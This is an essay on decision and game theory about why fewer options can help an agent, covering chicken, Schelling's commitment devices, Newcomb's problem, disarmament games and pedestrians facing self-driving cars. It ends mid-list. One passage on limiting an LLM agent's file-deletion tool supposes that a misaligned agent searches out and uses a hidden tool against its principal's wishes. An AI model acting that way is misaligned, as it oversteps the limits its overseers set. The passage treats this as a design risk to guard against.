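# When AI Agents Do Better with Fewer Options

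## Why an extra option should never hurt, and the assumptions behind that

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. The actions it can take at a given decision are its action set, or options. A basic result is that enlarging the action set cannot leave the agent worse off, because the agent can ignore the new actions. A diner who sees an unappetising new dish on the menu can still order the usual. Yet some agents gain by losing an action. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. A driver whose steering wheel is stuck does better if the other driver can see this, because the other driver then has a strong reason to swerve.

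Both situations come up in the design of AI systems. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result, and decides what to do next. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a search, a file edit or a payment. By the diner's reasoning, whoever chooses the agent's tools should include as many as possible, since the useless ones will do no harm.

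### The monotonicity argument

Write $u(x)$ for the payoff of action $x$, a number that is higher the better the outcome is for the agent. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are finite action sets and every action in $A$ is also in $B$, so that $A \subseteq B$. Then

$$\max_{x \in B} u(x) \;\geq\; \max_{x \in A} u(x).$$

To prove this, let $a^*$ be the best action in $A$. Since $a^*$ is also in $B$, the best action in $B$ has a payoff of at least $u(a^*)$.

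If the diner can have soup (worth 5) or fish (worth 8), the best available payoff is 8. Adding cold porridge worth 2 leaves it at 8, and adding a curry worth 9 raises it to 9. Whatever the new dish is worth, the best available payoff cannot fall below 8. The same proof works under uncertainty, such as when the diner cannot tell how fresh the fish is, if $u(x)$ stands for the expected payoff (the average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities) and the new dish does not change those probabilities.

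The psychologist Barry Schwartz rejects the default view but states it fairly in the IAI interview *Too much choice makes us less free*. On this view, people can always ignore options they do not need, so each addition improves somebody's life and makes nobody's worse. That conclusion goes well beyond what the inequality supports, because the proof concerns only one agent and that agent's own payoff. It does not establish whether an extra option is good for everyone, or for whoever employs the agent.

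Economists have a formal version of the default view, which goes back to Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). Kreps considered choices among menus. A menu is an action set regarded as something a person can choose now and then choose from later, as when someone books a restaurant in the morning and picks a dish in the evening. A person with a preference for flexibility finds every menu at least as good as each of its subsets. The economist Philipp Sadowski calls this property Monotonicity and writes Kreps's representation of such preferences as

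$$V(A) = \sum_{s \in S} \pi(s)\, \max_{x \in A} u_s(x),$$

where each $s$ is a state the person's tastes might be in by evening, $\pi(s)$ is the weight on that state, and $u_s(x)$ is the payoff of dish $x$ in it. Every term contains a maximum over the menu, so a longer menu can only push the terms up.

Suppose two moods are equally likely. In one, fish is worth 8 and steak 3; in the other, fish is worth 2 and steak 9. A restaurant with only fish is worth $(8+2)/2 = 5$, one with only steak $(3+9)/2 = 6$, and one with both $(8+9)/2 = 8.5$. Someone sure of their tastes would value the two-dish restaurant the same as its better dish. Here it is worth more than either dish alone, and Kreps proved that a person who ranks menus this way chooses as if uncertain about future tastes.

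Kreps assumed Monotonicity and derived the representation from it, so the theorem is no evidence that people always prefer the longer menu, or that they should. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini later dropped the assumption in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), extending Kreps's analysis to allow the agent to prefer commitment in some contingencies. Commitment means binding oneself before a decision so that some later actions are impossible or much less attractive. In the formula, some of the weights can then be negative, so an extra dish can lower the value of the menu.

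### What the proof takes for granted

The proof uses the same function $u$ on both sides of the inequality, and it supposes that the agent actually ends up with the maximum. Applying it to a real decision therefore requires four things:

1. Nobody else reacts to the action set.
2. The agent's preferences stay fixed, and an option the agent does not take costs nothing.
3. Evaluating the options is free and accurate.
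4. The chooser's goal is also the standard for judging the outcome.

If other people do react, an extra option can provoke a response that makes all of the agent's options worth less, so an agent can benefit from restricting itself. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) defines a strategic commitment as a promise to restrict one's own actions that brings a strategic benefit if the other players believe it. The restriction often carries a penalty, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out how odd it is that an agent may have to accept one just to give itself fewer options.

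Game theory studies decisions in which each party's payoff depends on what the others do. Players' reactions to one another can settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. A strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation the player might face. Two motorists are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. The monotonicity argument still holds in a limited form, since a player with more actions can do at least as well *while everyone else's strategy stays fixed*. But a new action for one player can move everyone to a different equilibrium, which that player may like less than the old one.

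When preferences change over time, an extra option can let a person undo what they earlier wanted for themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, discussed decisions, such as spending on a binge, where a person would choose one thing in advance but knows they will choose another when the moment comes. Even if they resist the temptation, doing so may take effort. Whether the person is better off without the option then depends partly on whether their earlier or later preferences count.

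When evaluation is costly or unreliable, the agent can waste its time on bad options or take one by mistake.

When an agent's goal differs from that of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, a new option can help the agent and hurt the principal. Suppose a waiter orders for a diner and earns a commission. Fish is worth 8 to the diner and 3 to the waiter. The kitchen then adds lobster, worth 4 to the diner and 6 to the waiter, so the waiter orders lobster instead. The waiter's payoff rises from 3 to 6, consistent with the inequality, but the diner's falls from 8 to 4. A claim that someone is "better off with fewer options" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether that means the agent, its principal, or everyone the decision affects.

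### Dworkin's challenge

The best-known philosophical attack on the default view is Gerald Dworkin's *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982). One of its targets was John Rawls, whose theory of justice grants each person the most extensive basic liberty compatible with a similar liberty for others. Rawls imagined representatives who choose a society's rules without knowing the particular wishes of the people they represent, some of whom might want less liberty than the maximum. According to *Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012), Rawls answered that nobody has to use a liberty they do not want, and Dworkin replied that everyone else receives the liberty too. If I choose not to pollute, I still have to breathe air that other people are free to pollute.

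That reply depends on other people using the option. An option can also harm the person who holds it, even if that person never chooses badly. The philosopher J. David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* describes several such cases, drawing on Schelling and Dworkin. A union leader whose members will not approve a pay cut bargains from strength. If the members authorize the leader to offer a cut, management may refuse to settle for anything less. The leader then has to concede or call a strike, and either choice leaves the leader worse off than having no authority to concede. A night cashier in a convenience store has a similar reason not to want the ability to open the safe. The cashier would sensibly open it at gunpoint, which makes the cashier worth robbing.

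Velleman's own subject is euthanasia. He assumes that patients are infallible about whether death would benefit them, so his argument doesn't depend on people making mistakes. He worries that a patient with a formal option to die can no longer go on living by default. Other people will see the patient as living by choice, and may expect a justification for it. A patient who would have been best off without the option could then rationally take it. Velleman rejects the charge of paternalism because, on his account, the harm comes from the offer and not from unwise use of it.

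A dinner invitation is a simpler example. Once I invite you, you can come or refuse, but you can no longer be absent without having refused. If being absent uninvited is worth 6 to you, attending 4, and refusing 2, then you get 6 before the invitation and 4 after it, because accepting is now your best choice.

This does not refute the inequality, because the invitation replaced the old option, although it looked like an addition. The old action set was {absent by default} and the new one is {attend, refuse}, so the first is not a subset of the second. A defender of monotonicity can always save the theorem by describing the outcomes this finely. But the theorem then no longer supports the practical advice people draw from it, that giving someone an extra option is harmless, unless one first checks that all the old outcomes are still available.

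Velleman observes that asking people first whether they would like to be invited usually puts them in the same awkward position as inviting them. So sometimes the only way to avoid the harm is for someone else to withhold the option without asking, which raises the question of who is entitled to do that. Dworkin's and Velleman's cases are counterexamples to the claim that an extra option never hurts, but they don't show how often extra options do harm.

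### Ideal, bounded and human choosers

In *Harmful Options* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considered extra options by asking what sort of mind is choosing. An extra option doesn't hurt an ideal reasoner, because if it is doing X and is offered Y, which it knows is worse, it keeps doing X. Yudkowsky held that such a reasoner should not regret having more options even in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which the chooser faces a reliable predictor.

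A bounded reasoner, meaning one with limited computing power, can do worse when options are added to those it already has, because it spends computation on evaluating them. Yudkowsky illustrates this by pointing out that anyone could write an unbeatable chess program in one line of code if the only legal move were always the winning one.

One reader of the essay objected that extra options can hurt for reasons other than the computation they require. However fast you think, a blind choice between a lady and a tiger is better than one between a lady and two tigers, because the second tiger lowers the chance of finding the lady from 1/2 to 1/3. This holds only if the chooser cannot tell which door is new. Otherwise, they can ignore that door and keep their 1/2 chance. Another reader noted that even an ideal reasoner can be harmed by an option that somebody has made to look better than it is.

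Extra options can also make people less happy with what they choose. Yudkowsky, drawing on the research behind Schwartz's book *The Paradox of Choice*, suggested that people feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so someone who picks one dessert from fourteen may dwell on the thirteen they gave up. Comparison can also make a good option less appealing, as when a luxury car seems slow beside a Ferrari and inefficient beside a Prius. I would not put much weight on the claim that extra options hurt people in general. When psychologists later pooled the experiments on choice overload, the average effect was close to zero, with extra options hurting in some experiments and helping in others.

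### Removing, hiding, penalising and advising

Four ways to keep an agent from taking an action are easy to confuse. Removal makes the action impossible for the agent. Hiding leaves it available but out of the agent's view until the agent asks for it. A penalty leaves it available but lowers its payoff. Advice is an instruction not to take the action, which stays available with the same payoff.

The night cashier shows why it matters which method an employer picks. A rule against opening the safe is advice, and a cashier with a gun to their head will break it. They will also accept a fine, unless the fine is worse than being shot. A penalty that severe would work much like removal, which is why the definition of commitment covers actions with severe consequences as well as impossible ones. Keeping the key in a back-room drawer is hiding, and the robber can demand that the cashier fetch it.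 Only a lock that the cashier cannot open removes the action. Even then, the cashier is safer only if robbers know about the lock, so the shop should put up a sign.

A developer can limit an LLM agent's use of a file-deletion tool by withholding it, hiding it from the initial list but letting the agent find it by searching, training the model with a lower reward for using it, or writing an instruction against it in the prompt. If the model picks badly from a long list, hiding the tool may be enough, since the model has fewer descriptions to compare. If deleting files serves the agent's goal but not its principal's, the agent can search for the hidden tool and use it. Withholding the tool prevents that, as long as no other tool can delete files, but the principal also loses every deletion that would have been useful.

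## Giving up an action when another party will respond: chicken and Newcomb's problem

A lock on the safe protects the night cashier because robbers who know about it go elsewhere. The game of chicken shows in simple numbers how giving up an action can change what someone else does. Two drivers, Ann and Bob, can each Dare (drive straight on) or Swerve. In each cell below, Ann's payoff comes first and Bob's second.

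| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Ann dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

Ann does better by daring if Bob swerves (5 against 3) and by swerving if Bob dares (1 against −9). The same goes for Bob, so there are two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In each, one driver dares and the other swerves. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and the game doesn't determine which one they will reach.

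There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise. If Bob dares with probability $p$, Ann's expected payoffs are

$$\text{Dare: } -9p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 14p, \qquad \text{Swerve: } p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p.$$

Ann is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at $p = 1/6$. By symmetry, she must also dare with probability $1/6$. Each driver's expected payoff is then $3 - 2/6 = 8/3$, and they crash with probability $1/36$. This is the natural prediction for two strangers with nothing to tell them apart, since it is the only equilibrium that treats them alike.

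If Ann loses the option to swerve and Bob sees this, he can swerve and get 1 or dare and get −9. He therefore swerves, and Ann gets 5. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, Ann gains 7/3 and Bob loses 5/3. Their combined payoff rises slightly because they no longer risk a crash. But if Bob also loses the option to swerve, they crash and each gets −9.

Suppose each driver can lock the steering wheel before the start without seeing whether the other has done so, and that if neither does, they play the mixed equilibrium. If Bob locks with probability $q$, Ann expects $5 - 14q$ from locking and $q + \tfrac{8}{3}(1-q)$ from not locking. These are equal at $q = 7/37$, about 19%, so there is an equilibrium in which each driver locks with that probability. Each then expects about 2.35, compared with 2.67 when locking is impossible, and the probability of a crash roughly doubles, from 2.8% to 5.4%.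 The ability to remove an action is itself an extra option, and in this equilibrium both drivers would be better off if neither had it.

### Schelling's conditions

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea of commitment as a graduate student from reviews of the founding book of game theory, without having read the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw commitment used all the time. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

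His main example is a man who would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house, which the seller knows. Announcing that he will pay only 16,000 would not persuade the seller, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over 21,000 in all, so the seller can either take 16,000 or keep the house. The penalty is large enough to have the same effect as removing his option to pay more. A forfeit of 3,000 would have been too small, because the seller could still have pushed the price up to 17,000.

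The seller has to know about the bet. Otherwise, Schelling wrote, the device is "a needless surrender of flexibility". In chicken, a hidden commitment can also leave a player much worse off. If Ann's wheel jams but Bob can't see that and is counting on her to swerve, she gets −9 instead of 1. As an example of making a commitment known, Schelling mentioned trucks with signs announcing that the driver does not control the alarm and lock.

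*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second party's view of the move is even slightly noisy. For example, suppose Bob is certain that Ann will leave her wheel free and swerve. If he glimpses a jammed wheel through fog, he assumes the fog misled him and dares anyway, so Ann has no reason to jam it. This depends heavily on Bob's being certain. Suppose instead that he misreads the wheel 1% of the time and thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance it was jammed. Seeing a jammed wheel then raises that chance to 50%, and by the formulas above, he swerves whenever it is over 1/6.

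For the same reason, Bob has to find the commitment believable but does not need to be sure of it. Schelling gives the example of a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets 10 dollars. The man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because that makes the threat more believable.

The commitment must also be hard to undo. The house seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for 16,000 otherwise. Since the third party collects nothing on a sale at 16,000, almost any offer is worth taking. Schelling suggested that the buyer could bet with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much.

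Finally, the commitment has to come before the other side's. Schelling imagined people bargaining by post, where an offer binds its writer on signing but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign incompatible offers, there is no sale. Someone who is known to be out of reach has an advantage, because no message can deter them. On the road, a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop leaves the other with what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid the accident. Schelling suggested, not very seriously, that the winner might be whoever first became fully and visibly insured. The other driver would have to yield, and could not do the same because no company would insure him.

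### Giving up some actions and keeping others

Ann gave up every action except Dare, but a player can often do better by giving up less. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) studied games in which two players first simultaneously restrict their own action sets, then choose from what remains. A firm restricts its actions when it limits its capacity, and a candidate does so by promising not to raise taxes by more than some percentage.

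According to Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, players in such models keep a second action so that they can credibly threaten anyone who departs from the expected play. For example, a café might buy bread from a bakery. The bakery chooses the quality first, and the café sees the bread before placing an order. The café's payoff is listed first.

| Café's order | Good bread | Poor bread |
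|---|---|---|
| Large | 6, 6 | −3, 9 |
| Small | 4, 3 | 1, 7 |
| None | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

When the café can place a large order, a small order or no order, it responds to good bread with a large order and to poor bread with a small one. The bakery gets 7 from baking poor bread and 6 from baking good bread, so it bakes poor bread and the café gets 1. Now suppose the café publicly gives up small orders, perhaps by signing with a delivery firm that only runs full vans. Its best response to poor bread is then to order nothing, which leaves the bakery with 0. The bakery therefore switches to good bread, and the café's payoff rises from 1 to 6.

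If the café had kept only the large order, the bakery would have baked poor bread and received a payoff of 9. The café has to give up the small order, which penalized the bakery only lightly for poor bread, but keep the option to refuse.

Bade and colleagues worked out which outcomes this kind of restriction can support. They include every Nash equilibrium of the original game and the outcome that would arise if either player moved first. Both players can sometimes do better than in the original equilibrium, but they generally cannot reach an efficient outcome, where neither could do better without making the other worse off. Players can achieve no more by restricting themselves in several steps than in one. The proofs apply to actions that lie on a scale, such as tax rates, with payoffs that have a single peak, and not to randomised play in games like chicken.

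All this assumes that players choose their own restrictions. Bizzotto and colleagues studied a leader who must pick from a fixed list of restrictions, and found that she can end up worse off than if she had no power to commit. In their example, two firms choose how much to produce. By their formula, the leader's profit is about 0.12 if neither firm can commit, and 0.40 if she can commit to any exact quantity. Suppose she must instead commit either to producing a quantity from 1/8 to 1/3 or to producing a quantity outside that range.

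That second set includes what she would have produced without commitment (5/11), but the gap in it creates another equilibrium, in which the follower expects her to produce only 1/8 and produces a lot itself. Her best reply falls in the gap, so the best she can do is produce 1/8 and earn about 0.02. A leader who expects this picks the first range, produces 1/3, and earns about 0.08. If she were also free not to commit, she could always secure at least the lowest profit she might get without commitment. It therefore matters whether an agent may decline a restriction that someone else designs.

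### Zero-sum games and the prisoner's dilemma

Ann gained from her jammed wheel because Bob also wanted to avoid a crash. Commitment has no benefit when the parties have no common interest. In a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalled a scholar who had assumed that conflict and common interest were separable until he read the book.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Let $u(x,y)$ be Ann's payoff when she plays $x$ and Bob plays $y$. The most she can guarantee herself with a finite action set $A$ is

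$$v(A) = \max_{p \in \Delta(A)} \; \min_{y} \; \sum_{x \in A} p(x)\,u(x,y),$$

where $\Delta(A)$ is the set of all ways of randomising over $A$. The monotonicity argument carries over: if $A \subseteq B$, she can give the extra actions probability zero, so $v(B) \geq v(A)$. Publicly removing one of her own actions can never raise the guarantee. John von Neumann's minimax theorem adds that every equilibrium of a finite zero-sum game gives her exactly this amount, so there is no better equilibrium for a removal to lead to.

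In matching pennies, for example, Ann and Bob each show a coin, and Ann wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. She can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing her coin. If she publicly gives up heads, Bob shows heads every time and she always loses.

The inequality also holds for Ann's guarantee in chicken. Swerving guarantees her 1, and losing that option cuts her guarantee to −9. She still comes out ahead because Bob is protecting himself rather than trying to hurt her. Against an opponent willing to die to make her crash, jamming the wheel would get her −9 instead of at least 1.

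A common interest is still not enough, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Each player can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating is a strictly dominated action, meaning that it does worse than a particular alternative, here defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so both players defect.

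If Ann alone gives up defecting, Bob still defects, and her payoff drops from 1 to 0. Giving up an action helped her in chicken because it changed Bob's best action, but here Bob's best action is to defect no matter what she is able to do.

Schelling's remedy was an enforceable promise. If Ann binds herself to cooperate when Bob does, and Bob moves first, he gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates. Ann must still be able to defect if he does. Removing defection from both players also works, as the next section explains. If the game lasts several rounds, a player can rule out defecting first and still be able to retaliate. In *Commitment games*, Renou (2009) showed that letting players rule out strategies in advance can lead to efficient outcomes in prisoner's dilemmas repeated a fixed number of times.

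### The car that always brakes

A self-driving car that always brakes for pedestrians has given up Dare and kept Swerve. If the car takes Ann's place and Bob is a pedestrian, Bob steps out every time. With the payoffs above, he gets 5 and the car gets 1.

Millard-Ball (2018) used chicken to analyse such encounters in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. In a summary for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he pointed out that pedestrians today usually wait for cars even where they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car has no such driver and obeys the law, so pedestrians have no reason to wait for it. He imagined Manhattan in 2050 gridlocked, with people crossing wherever they liked. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that, for passengers,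 it would be like driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds.

Pedestrians gain much of what the passengers lose, and Millard-Ball did not regard this outcome as simply bad. Cities could respond with fences and stricter policing of jaywalkers, or accept slower cars and build more streets for walking. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled the same conflict and suggested that it might call for new traffic rules.

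Schelling's visibility condition applies here too. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* noted that Millard-Ball's argument assumes pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves. As long as human drivers share the road and the cars look alike, pedestrians are still safer waiting.

One remedy is to give the car back a small chance of not yielding. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, used a version of chicken in which the car and the pedestrian approach each other in small steps, each choosing at every step to go fast or slow. Both become more likely to yield as they get closer, but the car always keeps some chance of not yielding, which can be tiny. A pedestrian who would save 5 seconds by stepping out, and who thinks a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds, should wait if the chance of the car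 not stopping is above 5 in a million. Soni and Fox add that the threat could instead be the car coming uncomfortably close, which people also dislike.

Soni and Fox tried this on a real vehicle with 27 people, who each crossed in front of it 20 times. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, participants had to take very small steps, and a passenger could cut the power at any moment. The experiment produced 572 data points at which the car and pedestrian were on course to collide. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the car in 43%. People became more likely to yield as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts, but the model fit best when it treated a collision as only as bad as losing 3 seconds, so participants were evidently not very afraid of being hit. The experiment also did not test a car that always yields, so it does not measure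 how much the car gained.

Its most telling result may be accidental. The passenger made three emergency stops for participants who walked in front of the car. Those participants said they were testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive if they hadn't known someone would stop the car.

Evidence from ordinary streets is mixed. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) describes a 2016 experiment by Rothenbucher and colleagues in which most pedestrians stepped in front of an apparently driverless car without hesitating, though they were more careful if it drove aggressively. In 2020, Jayaraman and colleagues found that people expected fully autonomous cars to always stop for them, but found no difference in how people behaved around such cars.

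The cars now on the road don't always brake, either. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reported that a Washington Post journalist in San Francisco had recorded more than a dozen times when Waymo's driverless taxis sped past as he tried to cross. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". A Waymo director told her that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the company had needed the change to expand in San Francisco.

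Some of that assertiveness is directed at other traffic, as when a car crosses a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, so the change doesn't prove that pedestrians had been exploiting the old cars. Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have, which suggests that a car can drive less politely and still be much safer than a human driver. Less polite driving may still have drawbacks that this figure doesn't measure. One man told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front.

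### Newcomb's problem

Pedestrians can take advantage of the braking car because they can predict that it will brake. In Newcomb's problem, the other party also predicts what the agent will do, and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers.

A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor is a superintelligence called Omega that has been right on all 100 occasions so far. Suppose here that it is right 99% of the time, whichever choice a person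 makes.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only the opaque box** | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| **Take both** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

On average, people who take only the opaque box receive $0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$ dollars, while people who take both receive $0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$ dollars.

Carol would take both boxes. Suppose somebody bolts down the transparent box before the prediction, so she can take only the opaque one, and the predictor takes this into account with its usual accuracy. She can now expect $990,000, which is $979,000 more than when she could take both.

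If somebody bolts down the 1,000-dollar box after the prediction, Carol loses 1,000 dollars, because the opaque box is already full or empty and she would have had 1,000 more in either case by taking both. The predictor expected her to take both, so the opaque box is probably empty, and her expected payoff falls from 11,000 to 10,000 dollars. This assumes that the predictor did not foresee the bolts. If it did, they influenced the prediction, and she is back in the earlier case. Here too, Schelling's timing condition requires the removal to come before the other side has committed itself.

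Causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, recommends taking both boxes. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* sets out the original arguments. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so tend to leave rich, while those who take both tend to leave poor. The argument for taking both is that the choice cannot change what is already in the box, so leaving 1,000 dollars behind is irrational, even if the predictor has decided to reward people with irrational dispositions. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes while accepting that nearly everyone who takes one ends up with a million dollars.

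A causal theorist can accept every number above. Before the prediction, Carol should be willing to pay up to 979,000 dollars to lose the option of taking both boxes. Once the boxes are in front of her, she should take both if she still can. She will say that others got rich because the predictor had put a million dollars in front of them, and that with the same full box she would have left with 1,001,000 dollars by taking both.

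Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner would never need the bolts, because it has no cause to regret an extra option. Suppose the rules first force it to take only the opaque box and then change, before the prediction, to let it take both. It would still take only the opaque box, the predictor would foresee this, and the reasoner would still expect 990,000 dollars. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that rationality should be judged by how well a pattern of behaviour turns out for the agent, and by that test taking one box is much better than taking both.

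Yudkowsky and the causal theorist disagree over what to compare. Yudkowsky compares kinds of agent, whose boxes differ because the predictor treats them differently, while the causal theorist compares two acts by one agent whose box is already full or empty. Philosophers remain split. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

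The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether the extra option hurts. Having it when the predictor makes its prediction costs Carol 979,000 dollars in expectation, but it costs Yudkowsky's agent nothing, because the predictor can tell that the agent won't use it. An agent that reliably declines an option does as well as one that lacks it, provided that the other party can detect this disposition.

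Chicken is harder to handle this way. If Bob could read Ann's mind, a firm resolve to dare would help her as much as a jammed wheel. But if Ann can read Bob's mind too, they can't both be the driver who dares while the other swerves. If both are unshakeably resolved to dare, they get −9 each, as they would if both wheels were jammed.

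## Two rivals giving up their most harmful actions together

In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players give up defecting, each gets 3 instead of 1. But a player who gives it up alone does worse, which matters because somebody has to go first. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) studied whether players can solve this problem by taking turns. In a disarmament game, the players alternately remove actions from their own action sets. When one declines to remove any more, they play whatever game is left.

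### Disarming in turns

Deng and Conitzer's first example is a prisoner's dilemma with a third action, called Painful. Ann chooses the row, and her payoff comes first.

| | Defect | Cooperate | Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0.1, 0 |
| **Painful** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Defect strictly dominates Cooperate and Painful, so without disarmament both players defect and get 1. Suppose Ann removes Defect. Bob still does best by defecting, but Ann's best reply is now Painful, which gives them 0.5 each. If Bob then removes Defect too, both do best by cooperating and get 3. Bob therefore prefers to disarm, and Ann, who can foresee this, is willing to go first. Without Painful, Ann could not hurt Bob for continuing to defect. He would keep Defect and get 4, so she would never disarm first.

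Players who lack such a threat can still disarm by degrees. A mixed strategy is one that randomises over actions, and players can restrict their mixed strategies by capping how often they may defect. In the game without Painful, both players will defect as often as their caps allow. If Ann's cap is $p$ and Bob's is $q$, Ann's payoff works out as

$$3 + p - 3q.$$

Ann loses 0.1 when she lowers her own cap by 0.1, but gains 0.3 when Bob lowers his by the same amount. Suppose both caps start at 1 and the two take turns halving them, with Ann going first. Just after one of Ann's cuts, Bob's cap is $q$ and hers is $q/2$. Bob would get $3 + q - 3(q/2) = 3 - q/2$ by stopping there, which is less than the 3 that each of them approaches by continuing, so he continues. But Ann must not cut too fast, because if she lowered her cap to less than a third of Bob's, he would get more than 3 by stopping.

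The last cut is still a problem, because whoever makes it gives something up and gets nothing in return. If the players know which cut is the last, nobody makes it, and then nobody makes the one before it either. Deng and Conitzer solve this by tossing a biased coin after each cut to decide whether disarmament ends, so nobody making a cut knows whether it is the last. With halving, this works as long as the chance of ending is at most 1/3 each time.

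The main result covers all finite two-player games in which players can cap the probability of playing an action. If the players could produce a pair of payoffs by randomising, and it gives each more than they could guarantee themselves against a hostile opponent, then some equilibrium of gradual disarmament gives both at least that much, or comes as close as they like. This fails if players can only remove whole actions, as the ordinary prisoner's dilemma shows. In that case, deciding whether a particular outcome is reachable is NP-complete, which roughly means that every known method can take impossibly long on large games.

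A cap on a probability can also represent a quantity, such as the share of its forces a country keeps. *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) models this directly. Suppose each side has a weapon whose use raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers the other side's by 2. Both sides use it, and each gets −1. If they take turns scrapping half of what they have left, the losses halve each round and approach zero. A similar result holds for any number of players.

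These results show that good outcomes are reachable, but not which outcome the players will choose. Disarmament games always have an equilibrium in which nobody disarms. In chicken, gradual disarmament could lead to an outcome that favours Ann or one that favours Bob, so they still have to settle who gets the better deal.

### A ban on strong weapons

Some bans avoid that quarrel. Suppose Ann and Bob now lead rival countries in a border dispute. Each can Dare (press the claim) or Swerve (back down), with either strong or mild weapons.

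| | Strong, Dare | Strong, Swerve | Mild, Dare | Mild, Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong, Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| **Strong, Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| **Mild, Dare** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Mild, Swerve** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each country does better with either strong action than with either mild one, whatever the other side does. If Bob has strong weapons, Ann gets at least −9 with strong weapons and −10 with mild ones. If Bob has mild weapons, she gets 10 with strong weapons and at most 5 with mild ones. Both countries therefore choose strong weapons, which leaves them in the top left corner of the payoff table, playing the game of chicken from the previous section.

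If Ann gives up strong weapons and Bob doesn't, she gets −10, which is worse than an all-out clash. Disarming in turns also fails if they can only remove whole weapons, because after Ann's move Bob would get 10 and have no reason to disarm.

If both give up strong weapons at once, they play in the bottom right corner. Every payoff $v$ in the top left has become

$$0.5v + 2.5$$

in the matching cell. A clash costs each side 2 instead of 9. A country that backs down alone gets 3 instead of 1, two that both back down get 4 instead of 3, and one that dares successfully still gets 5. The formula moves every payoff halfway towards 5, the most either side could have hoped for, so nobody loses in any of the four outcomes.

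With mild weapons, daring gives Ann $5 - 7p$ and swerving gives her $4 - p$, where $p$ is the chance that Bob dares. So she should dare if $p$ is below 1/6, the same threshold as with strong weapons.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. The ban is a *safe* Pareto improvement because it leaves both sides at least as well off however they would have played the original game. Showing this takes two assumptions:

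1. Players never use strictly dominated actions, and dropping those actions from the game does not change how they play it.
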